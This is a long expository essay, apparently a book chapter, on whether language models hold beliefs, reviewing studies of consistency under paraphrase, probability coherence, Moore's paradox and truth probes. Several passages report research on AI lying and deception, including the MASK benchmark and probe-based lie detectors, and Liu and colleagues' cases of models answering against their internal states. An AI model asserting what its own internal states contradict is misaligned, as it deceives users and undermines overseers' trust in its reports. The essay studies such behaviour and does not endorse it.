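If a rewording lowers a model's probability of answering "yes" from 0.9 to 0.6, its answers to the two wordings will differ 42 percent of the time. Two answers to the same wording will differ 33 percent of the time, averaged over the two wordings, so the rewording accounts for only 9 percentage points of the disagreement.

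Many researchers set the temperature to 0, but this makes near ties look like firm conflicts. If "yes" has a probability of 0.51 under one wording and 0.49 under another, the two answers will always disagree at temperature 0, even though the probabilities differ by only 0.02.

### Early results on small models

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) took this measure from Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who had used ParaRel, a collection of paraphrased queries, to show in 2021 that the language models of the time often answered factual questions inconsistently. Hase and colleagues fine-tuned models with about 100 million weights, tiny by current standards, to answer questions, then tested them on pairs such as "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" and "What team is Ali Kanaan associated with?" The models gave matching answers to 69.5 percent of the pairs.

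Consistency was only 25.8 percent on a second set of facts, but some of those questions had several right answers. One question was about an award the chemist Mary Good had received, and she had received more than one. A model that named a different award for each wording would count as inconsistent even if all its answers were correct.

The models were much more consistent when they were right. On the first set of questions, consistency was 91.8 percent when the model had answered the original question correctly and 61.4 percent when it had not. A model that has not stored a fact has to guess, and the wording can easily change its guess.

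Another of their experiments supports this explanation. After the researchers used ordinary further training to correct one wrong answer, the model's answers to paraphrases of that question matched the new answer 94.4 percent of the time. So these models could treat two wordings as equivalent once they had learned an answer. Their earlier inconsistency probably came more from having no settled answer than from failing to recognize that the questions were the same.

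### Formatting, and how researchers score answers

Changes to formatting had larger effects. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied only details such as separators, capital letters and spacing in 2023, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) still found that changing the separator between the worked examples in a prompt could shift accuracy by 30 points.

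It is hard to say that a model believes an answer if an extra space can change it, but some of these swings came from how the answers were scored. One common method compares the probabilities the model gives to each answer option and ignores the text it writes. Another searches the model's text for an exact phrase. Either method can mark a model wrong when it gives the right answer in an unexpected form.

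Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 templates that varied the instructions and option labels but not the task. They scored the answers by these rigid methods and again with a language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. For Gemma 2, on a set of science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 with rigid scoring to 0.005 with the language model as judge. They did not rerun Sclar's experiments, so we can't tell from their result how much of the 76-point gap was due to scoring.

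Human graders then checked a sample of the answers. For 73 percent of the questions, a model was right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. For the other 27 percent, whether it was right depended on the template, even though its average accuracy stayed steady. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, likewise concludes that later models depend less on carefully chosen examples but may still respond to changes in phrasing and output format.

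### Steady scores, unsteady answers

A model's average score can stay the same while its individual answers change, because a rewording may make one answer wrong and another right. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in 13 models, the most capable of which was GPT-4.1, from 2025. They had another model paraphrase each question, discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, and used two automatic methods to check that the meaning was the same. Human readers judged that 92 to 98 percent of the pairs they saw asked the same thing. The researchers used no random sampling.

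These were the results for GPT-4.1:

| Test | Subject | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Questions whose grade changed with the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions, many obscure | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 | Harder mathematics | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% |

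The last column counts a question if even one wording changed the grade, so its figures rise as more wordings are tried. On the two factual tests, switching from answering wrongly to declining to answer also counted as a change.

Faghih and colleagues argue that a model which answers correctly under at least one wording often has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it under the others. That is plausible for some questions, but more wordings also give a model more chances to guess correctly. They tested the idea by having models paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it. GPT-4.1's share of correct answers rose slightly, from 39.4 to 41.8 percent. GPT-3.5, an older model, attempted many questions it had previously declined, but most of the additional answers were wrong. Its share of correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 percent, while its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5 to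 68.2 percent.

Consistency is evidence of belief only if the model actually answers the questions. In the same study, the grade of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights changed on only 4.2 percent of SimpleQA questions, fewer than for GPT-4.1, but this was because it declined to answer about 95 percent of the questions.

Among models that commit to an answer, larger ones are generally more consistent. In the Qwen 3 family, the share of school mathematics questions whose grade changed fell from 47.6 percent in the smallest model to 16.5 percent in the largest. Thinking also made these models more consistent, though not completely.

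### Consistency as a test for belief

Some researchers use consistency to decide whether a model has a belief. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, wanted to measure lying. A lie contradicts what the speaker believes, so they first had to find out what each model believed. They asked a neutral question about a claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent, and repeated it until they had three answers. For yes-or-no claims, they added two indirect questions about related details. If the answers clashed, they recorded the model as having "no belief" about the claim.

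Larger models passed these checks more often, in tests of models ranging from small Llama and Qwen models to systems such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Random guessing would rarely pass, since five guesses at a yes-or-no question all match only one time in 16.

But the checks can also reject a fairly confident model. If a model gives one answer 90 percent of the time, its three direct answers will not all match in 27 percent of cases (1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³). "No belief" in this benchmark therefore covers both ignorance and moderate confidence. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) based a similar test on Schwitzgebel's condition in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*. They add that consistent answers to test questions may not carry over to other settings.

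### Settled facts, obscure facts and values

Recent models rarely make mistakes when a question with a clear answer is simply reworded. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, April 2026) tested models on 300 logic and general knowledge questions and on simple rewordings of them. For example, "Is it true that cats are mammals?" became "Based on established facts, is the statement 'cats are mammals' accurate?" GPT-5.4 answered both versions correctly in 98.7 percent of cases, o4-mini in 99.7 percent, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 94.3 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 in 94.0 percent. Adding or moving a negation caused more errors in most of the models.

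Models' answers about obscure facts change more with wording, as GPT-4.1's results on SimpleQA show. They are also less accurate. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 for factual accuracy when writing about well-known subjects and between 0.50 and 0.63 on obscure ones. That study did not reword its questions, but Hase and colleagues had found that wrong answers vary more with wording than right ones, so some of the instability on obscure facts is probably due to models lacking the information.

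The wording of a question seems to have very little effect on whether a model has heard of something. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested which people and things 36 models could recognize. Differences between the subjects accounted for 53 percent of the variation in the results, and wording for a negligible part. In borderline cases, rewording the question could still change the response from an answer to "unknown". Calderon and colleagues also found no significant effect of phrasing on the recall of facts from Wikipedia. Neither result rules out changes to individual answers, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

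How often a model changes its answer to a question of value depends on the kind of rewording. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected about 129,000 judgments of moral dilemmas from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models. Superficial changes to the text reversed 7.5 percent of the verdicts, but most of that could be noise, since the models gave a different verdict on 4 to 13 percent of exact repeats. Telling the same story from another person's point of view reversed 24.3 percent, well above the noise. The unstable verdicts were concentrated in the morally ambiguous dilemmas, where a thoughtful person might also waver.

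*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found that rewording had little effect on models' decisions. Its researchers gave four models 262 decision problems, each in its original wording and in a paraphrase, and collected four answers to each paraphrase. In DeepSeek V4 Pro, the behavior they tracked fell from 14.7 to 11.7 percent of answers, a change small enough to be chance, and they found no reliable shift in the other three models. These averages show that the paraphrases did not push the models in one direction, but individual decisions may still have changed.

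### When a user states a false belief

One well-known inconsistency turned out to be largely a misunderstanding. In *Belief in the Machine* (2024), Suzgun, Gur and colleagues gave models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true. The models confirmed the user's belief 92.1 percent of the time when it was true but 54.4 percent when it was false. In the version published in 2025, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 98.2 percent on true beliefs to 64.4 percent on false ones, and DeepSeek R1's from over 90 percent to 14.4 percent.

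The models appeared unable to report a belief that the user had stated one sentence earlier. But in the 2024 tests they did better with false beliefs held by someone other than the user, confirming 80.7 percent of them, which suggests that they have some grasp of the difference between believing something and its being true.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, identified the cause of the errors by reading the reasoning that ten models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families wrote before answering. In one case, the user said they supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 wrote that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, then answered no, as if it had been asked whether the claim was true. On false claims, models that checked the facts this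 way were right 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 75.8 percent for the rest.

Models that fact-check might simply find these questions harder, so the researchers also changed the instructions. An earlier version of the study, *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, tested nine models and found that telling them not to fact-check raised accuracy on false claims from 51 to 88 percent. The later version tested ten models and averaged the results over four phrases, such as "I believe" and "I am certain". Accuracy was 48.3 percent with neither instruction, 80.7 percent when the models were told not to fact-check, and 37.2 percent when they were told that they must.

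The right answer was always yes, so an instruction that just made models more willing to say yes would also have raised their scores. The researchers moved "yes" to different positions among the options, but this rules out only a preference for a position. A better control would be to ask about a belief the user had never stated.

A tendency to say yes explains the results for "I seriously doubt that X" less well. A model that checks whether the user's attitude is justified should say yes when the user doubts a false claim and no when the user doubts a true one. As this predicts, the models reversed their usual pattern and scored about 14 points higher on false claims than on true ones.

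We can therefore learn little from the failure about whether these models understand belief, and it is even some evidence that they have beliefs of their own. Gemma 3 had to draw on information about the First Crusade to reject the story about Urban III, and it did so unprompted, as Schwitzgebel's second condition requires. But this does not fully explain the failures, because the models still failed on about a fifth of the false claims with the instruction in place.

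### When the wording is no excuse

A misunderstanding can excuse a changed answer if the answers agree once the researcher spells out the intended question, as with the word "unfinished" in the bridge example. The questions about users' beliefs largely pass this test. A change in a moral story's point of view might pass too, because a reader may suspect that someone telling their own story has left things out. A researcher could check by adding that the account is complete and accurate and seeing whether the verdicts still differ.

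Some rewordings are hard to read. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) has a model rewrite factual questions to expose errors while keeping the questions' meaning, and suggests using double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. If a model fails on these questions but answers the plain versions correctly, its failure is better evidence of trouble reading the question than of a missing belief.

That excuse doesn't apply when both wordings are plain, the question has one correct answer, and the model, asked in a fresh conversation, answers that the two questions mean the same thing. If its answers still differ after the researcher has allowed for noise and scoring errors, the model either has no settled answer or can recall it only with the right cue. Many of the SimpleQA questions on which GPT-4.1 gave inconsistent answers are probably like this, since they are short and the paraphrases were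 in ordinary English.

For those questions, a dispositionalist would say that the model lacks the belief or is somewhere between having and lacking it, while a representationalist would still have to find out whether the model stores the answer. For an interpretationist, the pattern across subjects matters more than any one question. A model whose answers vary on obscure facts but stay the same on settled ones is fairly predictable, and so are people, whose survey answers also change with the wording. Sensitivity to wording can therefore mean that a model lacks particular beliefs, but it does not make the model incoherent enough to have none.

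## Can a model believe a claim and also accept its negation?

Schwitzgebel's third condition for belief* is that a model rarely outputs the negation of the claim. The language models of 2020 did badly on this condition. Allyson Ettinger found that BERT, an early model that fills in missing words, tended to complete both "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___" with "bird". In the same year, Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze found that such models hardly distinguished statements from their negations, completing both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly".

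Word association explains much of this. A gap-filling model learns which words tend to appear together, and "fly" appears near "birds" with or without a "not" between them. Also, "A robin is a ___" has a few good endings, but almost any noun makes "A robin is not a ___" true. Since no true ending stands out, the model chooses the word most strongly associated with the rest of the sentence. Kassner and Schütze could even create an association by putting "Talk?" in front of "Birds can ___", which tended to make the models fill the gap with "talk".

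BERT was predicting a missing word, which isn't the same as accepting a claim. Later models answer questions, and they handle "not" much better. But in tests from April 2026, Gu and Chen still found that negation caused more errors than plain rewording. A finer test is to ask a model for the probability of a claim and of its negation.

### Two bets that lose money together

Degrees of belief in a claim and its negation should sum to 1:

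P(claim) + P(not claim) = 1

Suppose a model gives 0.80 to the claim that the Ardle Bridge will close for repairs this year and 0.45 to the claim that it won't. Suppose also that one ticket pays 1 if the bridge closes and another pays 1 if it doesn't. Someone who treats those degrees of belief as fair prices will buy both tickets for a total of 1.25. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer loses 0.25 whether or not the bridge closes. If the two numbers summed to less than 1, a bookmaker could profit by buying both tickets instead of selling them. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss a Dutch book.

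*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) relies on the statistician Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it. The paper measures incoherence as the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit staked, which equals the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent. For the bridge, the nearest coherent pair is 0.675 and 0.325, so each probability has to move by 0.125.

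Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 possible outcomes for a stock's next-day return, with each question in a separate session. One especially incoherent set of answers gave probabilities of 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise and 0.8167 for a small move in either direction, although the first two sum to only 0.7833. The guaranteed profit from betting at a model's stated probabilities ranged from about 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to forecast better, but a forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still inaccurate, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent. Andrews and Sarkar caution that they measured responses, which may not correspond to beliefs.

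### Red, blue and not red

Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, tested the rule on three small models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. They wrote 24 miniature worlds, each with exactly two possible outcomes. In one, a sealed box holds a single token that is either red or blue. They prompted the model to play a participant who began with some probability that the token was red, such as 0.25, and who could see four other participants' probabilities. A second prompt gave all the probabilities for blue instead, so 0.25 became 0.75. The model's two answers should sum to 1.

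Some prompts also included an audit record that stated the token's color. With that record, Qwen's answers summed to exactly 1 in 215 of 288 pairs and Llama's in 210 of 288. Qwen's sums differed from 1 by an average of 0.17 over all 288 pairs, so the average difference in the 73 pairs that failed must have been about 0.67. In those pairs, Qwen typically gave both outcomes a high probability or both a low one, even though the prompt said which had occurred. Its failures were mostly in three of the six kinds of world, which concerned the order of two events, membership in a set, and whether a number was below a threshold.

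In all three models, the gaps were two to ten times as large as the changes caused by paraphrasing. They also persisted when the researchers averaged 80 answers to each prompt, so sampling noise can't explain them.

Difficulty with negation cannot be the whole cause either, because the main test described both outcomes without negation, as "red" and "blue". Replacing "blue" with "not red" widened the gaps for Qwen and Llama but narrowed them for Gemma.

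Another possible cause is a tendency to agree with whatever claim the prompt shows, which would push both answers up. In a related test that used prompts from a simulated social network, Qwen's pairs summed to 1.18 on average, which is consistent with this explanation. But when Imel and Qi put the original source text back into those prompts, the average fell to about 0.89, which doesn't fit a constant tendency to agree.

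These results are weak evidence about what the models themselves believe. All three models are small, and they were prompted to play a participant, so the numbers may reflect the character they were playing.

### Separate conversations and shared ones

Larger models also give incoherent probabilities when asked about a claim and its negation in separate conversations. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models to forecast real events. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35 percent probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026. In another, it gave an 88 percent probability that China would not. These add up to 123 percent, so someone who bet on both outcomes at those odds would be certain to lose money.

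The researchers also tested whether models gave two descriptions of the same event the same probability, and whether they ever gave a narrower event a higher probability than a broader one that included it. They wrote ten scenarios for each of the three rules. When the questions came in separate conversations, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. When all the questions came in one conversation, Gemini broke a rule in three of the 30 scenarios, and Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights, in one. The researchers counted any deviation as a violation, so a pair like 50 and 55 percent counted as much as the answers about Taiwan.

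A model that can see its earlier answer of 35 percent only has to subtract it from 1 to get a consistent probability for the negation. Its coherence within a conversation therefore shows that it can apply this rule, but not that it had a settled estimate before anyone asked. The model does meet Cherniak's requirement that a believer sometimes remove an inconsistency when one arises. Filbry and colleagues suggest that the separate answers clash because the model has no lasting representation behind them. A stored estimate reported with slight noise each time would also produce clashes, but the noise would have to be large to turn one estimate into both 35 and 88.

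When the prompt contains the evidence, newer models pass the simple test even across separate conversations. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, short invented records and asked for each probability in a fresh conversation. For every model, the median error in sums that should have equaled 1 was at most 0.02. The records determine the right probability, whereas a model asked about Taiwan has to come up with one. The two studies also used different models, so newer training may explain part of the improvement.

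Some of these models were less coherent when a question had a hidden intermediate step. In one of Potash's items, a newspaper has a 0.258 chance of being careful. A textile plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The overall probability that the plant will close must then be

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

On questions of this kind, GPT-6.1 Sol's and Claude Opus 5.5's direct answers were within 2 percentage points, on average, of the figure implied by their answers about the parts. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 were less coherent, and some of their incoherence remained when Potash reworded the questions. In all seven models, larger gaps between the direct and implied figures went with larger errors.

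Coherence also governs how evidence should change a degree of belief. Suppose a model gives two explanations equal probability, then gives a piece of evidence a probability of 0.9 under the first explanation and 0.3 under the second. By Bayes' rule, its degree of belief in the first should rise to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If the model reports 0.95, that contradicts its earlier answers, whichever explanation is true. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison with four fixed hypotheses and found that models do not consistently follow Bayes' rule. Thinking greatly reduced the inconsistency in a guessing game about animals. Filbry and colleagues found that models drifted away from Bayes' rule when they answered at once, but that Gemma 4 with thinking stayed mostly consistent through ten questions.

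### Asserting a claim while denying belief in it

A chatbot that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France may then deny having any beliefs. The two replies are consistent, but together they resemble a sentence that puzzled the philosopher G. E. Moore, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. Moore's explanation was that people who assert something imply that they believe it, so the second half denies what the first half implies.

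Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models recognize that Moore's sentences are odd. Eleven were versions of Qwen 3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4, and the other was Claude Haiku 5.5. Almost all ranked Moore's sentences as people do, as less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than contradictions. Their judgments also depended on what the speaker was doing. Models with thinking accepted a Moore sentence 53 percentage points more often when a pupil was only reading its first half aloud from a worksheet, while the increase for an ordinary sentence was 6 points.

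The researchers then asked the models what a speaker with certain evidence and beliefs would say, and separately what evidence and beliefs might lead a speaker to say a given sentence. The two sets of answers were inconsistent. If the evidence showed rain but the speaker believed it was dry, the models predicted that the speaker would say only that it was not raining. But when given Moore's sentence, they attributed it to a speaker with that same evidence and belief. Moore's name appeared in the reasoning of the Qwen models and Haiku more than 89 percent of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and do not work it out from what a speaker must believe.

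The models in this study were judging other people's sentences, so the chatbot's two replies are a separate problem. If the chatbot was asserting "Paris", its denial of belief is as absurd as Moore's sentence. If its answer was more like the pupil's reading, the denial is not absurd, but the answer is not evidence of belief.

### Adding a memory and a checker

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) tried to make a model's answers coherent without retraining it. They used Macaw, a question-answering model, which accepted about 98 percent of the true statements they gave it but also many false ones. For example, it accepted that a pine is a plant and also that a pine is a vertebrate, and it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom.

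Their system stored each answer in a memory along with the model's confidence in it. A second program then checked the answers against 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". It looked for the set of changes that would conflict least with the rules and with the model's more confident answers. Under one rule, nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate. The program changed "a pine is a vertebrate" to false, because Macaw had also accepted that a pine is a tree, and denying that a pine is a plant would have broken more rules.

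The researchers defined consistency as the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied. The checker raised consistency from 72.5 to 96.0 percent, and an accuracy score rose from 69.3 to 85.8. The checker also made mistakes, and once classified a rat as a cat on the grounds that rats catch mice and have tails.

Kassner and colleagues attribute the resulting beliefs to the whole system. A dispositionalist has reason to agree, because the system answers that a pine is not a vertebrate, while Macaw alone would still answer that it is. For a representationalist, the system's memory, which Macaw alone lacks, contains unusually clear candidates for belief, because each entry has content and affects later answers.

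The division is less clear when the system feeds earlier answers back to Macaw. Macaw first answered that a swallow has gills, but it answered no when the prompt included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. Macaw made that inference itself, although the system's memory supplied the earlier answer. Recent chatbots need no separate program for this, since the conversation can serve as the memory and the model can check its answers while thinking. The coherence that Filbry and colleagues found within one conversation may therefore belong to an instance, even if the weights alone don't settle on a single answer.

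### Which models ought to be coherent?

The rules of rationality apply to people, who are irrational if they hold contradictory beliefs, but not to toasters. In *Are language models rational?*, Thomas Hofweber, Elias Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ask whether these rules apply to language models. Their argument starts from the idea that belief aims at truth. It is fine to imagine that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't, but a mistake to believe it.

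A model that has only been pretrained is optimized for a different goal, predicting text. Its internal states work well if they help it do this, even if they represent the world falsely. The training text is full of contradictions, so a model that reproduces them is doing what it was trained to do. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such models have no beliefs, and that the requirement to be coherent does not apply to them.

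Further training can give a model's internal states truth as an aim, and so make them beliefs, if human raters reward truthful answers. Connecting the model to a camera might do the same by tying those states to what is in front of the camera, and so might training on text selected for its truth. Once a model aims at truth, it ought to be coherent, because at least one of any two contradictory beliefs is false.

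Hofweber and colleagues make a similar case for degrees of belief, which they define from the probabilities of the model's replies:

degree of belief in p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Here "yes" and "no" stand for every way of agreeing or disagreeing. Suppose a model is asked whether the Ardle Bridge will close, and it has a 0.72 probability of saying yes, 0.18 of saying no and 0.10 of saying something else. Its degree of belief that the bridge will close is the probability of yes divided by the combined probability of yes and no, or 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80. Asked whether the bridge will stay open, the same model might say yes with probability 0.36 and no with probability 0.44, so its degree of belief that the bridge will stay open is 0.36 / 0.80 = 0.45. The definition doesn't require the two degrees of belief to sum to 1, so a model can have degrees of belief and still be incoherent.

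To show that it should not be, they cite a result that the philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998. Score a set of degrees of belief by its squared distance from the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false and a lower score is better. For every incoherent set, some coherent set scores better however things turn out:

| Degrees of belief (closes, stays open) | Score if the bridge closes | Score if it stays open |
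|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.45 | 0.243 | 0.943 |
| 0.675 and 0.325 | 0.211 | 0.911 |

Further training may not make a model aim at truth. Raters reward what they take to be true, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, but they also reward helpfulness and style. It is also hard to tell whether a particular incoherent answer is a failure of reason or a faithful copy of incoherent text. Coherence does not show which models aim at truth either. Hofweber and colleagues hold that models with pretraining alone have no beliefs, yet *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, a 2025 study, found that the larger and more capable of these models followed Bayes' rule more closely.

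### A dilemma for the argument from inconsistency

This account suggests a reply to the argument that models are too incoherent to have beliefs. If a model is not required to be coherent, its incoherence is not a fault. If it is required to be coherent, that is because it has beliefs that ought to fit together, and its incoherence shows only that some of them are bad. Either way, the incoherence does not show that the model has no beliefs.

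The second half of the reply is sound as long as the fault in question is irrationality. *Are language models rational?* derives the requirement from the nature of belief, and people whose degrees of belief are incoherent still have degrees of belief. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) allows the same for models, whose reported beliefs may guide their decisions without obeying the laws of probability. But an inconsistency can be a fault even where there are no beliefs, as when a bank's two ledgers disagree. A company can therefore call its chatbot's contradictory forecasts a defect without saying that the chatbot has beliefs.

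The first half of the dilemma does not work against followers of Davidson. They claim that pervasive incoherence would leave nothing to count as a belief, not that a model does wrong by being incoherent. Similarly, two people who make almost nothing but illegal moves are not playing chess, so it would be odd to accuse them of cheating. The argument from inconsistency can therefore survive the dilemma, but only if models are incoherent almost everywhere.

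The experiments on recent models don't show incoherence on that scale. The large gaps come mainly from small models and from questions that are asked in separate conversations and that nothing in the prompt settles. A model that gives 35 percent and 88 percent to opposite forecasts about Taiwan probably has no settled degree of belief about a blockade. But the same model usually gives consistent probabilities when the questions appear together, which would be hard to explain if it had no grasp of how the claims were related.

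## Which is the belief when internal states and answers disagree?

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) describes a language model that gave "yes" a high probability when asked whether Sting is a police officer. Sting is a singer whose band was called the Police. A probe trained on the model's activations gave "no" the higher probability.

If beliefs are internal states, as representationalists hold, the model might have believed that Sting is not a police officer and failed to say so. But a probe is a separate program that researchers train for their own purposes, so its output may not reflect what the model believes.

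### How a probe works

To build a probe, researchers collect statements they can label true or false, such as "Scandium has the atomic number of 21" (true) and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" (false). They feed each statement to the model and record its activations at one layer. They usually use the activations for a token at the end of the statement, because activations for earlier tokens don't depend on the words that follow.

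This gives a list of thousands of numbers for each statement, called x. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight of its own, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p(true) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose x has only two numbers, 2 and −1, the probe's weights w are 1.5 and 0.5, and b is −0.5. The sum is (1.5 × 2) + (0.5 × −1) − 0.5 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the probe classifies the statement as true. Training adjusts w and b to bring the output close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones, while the language model's weights stay fixed. The probe's input is only the activations, not the words. If the probe succeeds, w picks out a direction in the space of activations that separates true statements from false ones. Researchers call this a truth direction.

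The probe then has to classify statements it was not trained on. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tested this on the language model OPT-6.7b with 6,084 statements on six subjects. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so a probe could not succeed just by learning facts about animals, for example. Their probes were small neural networks, which can detect more complicated patterns than linear probes can. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the experiment with LLaMA 30b, where their probes classified 69 to 97 percent of statements correctly, depending on the subject and the layer.

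### A probe trained without labels

A probe that learns from human labels may learn what people consider true, and it can't learn from questions that nobody can answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "yes" and one answering "no", and had a probe give each a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimized this quantity:

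loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is 0 when the two probabilities sum to 1, as degrees of belief in a claim and its negation should. A probe could do that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalizes indecision. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.05 (0.1² + 0.2²). The researchers also subtracted the average activations of all the "yes" statements from those of each "yes" statement, and did the same for "no", so that the probe would not simply learn to detect those words.

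Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, this method was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. When the prompt began with examples of wrong answers, the accuracy of answers from UnifiedQA, a model built to answer questions, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while this method's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. Most of the other models were not misled by such examples, so this result depends on one model.

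The method has two limits as a measure of belief. Swapping "true" and "false" leaves the loss unchanged, so training does not determine which end of the direction means "true". The researchers used whichever labeling gave the higher accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann add that the loss's second term pushes every answer toward 0 or 1. A probe lowers its loss by changing 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01, even if the model is unsure, so the probe's output can't be read as the model's degree of belief.

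### What most disagreements look like

Liu and colleagues compared probes trained with labels to direct answers in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. These were the accuracies for GPT-J:

| Questions | Direct answers | Probe | Average of the two, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| General yes-or-no questions | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Science exam questions | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| True and false factual claims | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

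The comparison gives the probe an advantage because it had learned from many labeled examples, while the model answered without any. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL further on correct answers, its direct answers became more accurate than the probe by 6.9 points on the science questions and 4.0 points on the factual claims.

The researchers sorted the disagreements by how confident the model and the probe were. In most cases, at least one had low confidence. Often the model gave a wrong answer with high confidence while the probe's probability was near 0.5, which the researchers call confabulation. If a model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.95 and a probe assigns "no" a probability of 0.55, we have little reason to say that the model secretly believes "no".

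Cases in which the model was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right were rare on the first two sets of questions. There were many such cases only among the factual claims, where the probe also made many errors and the model's direct answers were no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues suspect that better prompts would have changed this pattern. They followed earlier researchers in calling these cases deception, but did not claim that the models intended anything.

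### Right answers that the model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that a model can identify internally but does not produce. They asked three models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 9 billion weights, about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. Then they scored each candidate answer in several ways and measured how well each way of scoring separated right answers from wrong ones:

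K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These were the scores for Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights:

| Candidate answer | Right? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe's score |
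|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Across all the questions, K was on average 40 percent higher for the probe than for the best score based on the model's outputs. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama 3. In 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Excluding cases where the model had produced the right answer in other words lowered this to 7.2 percent.

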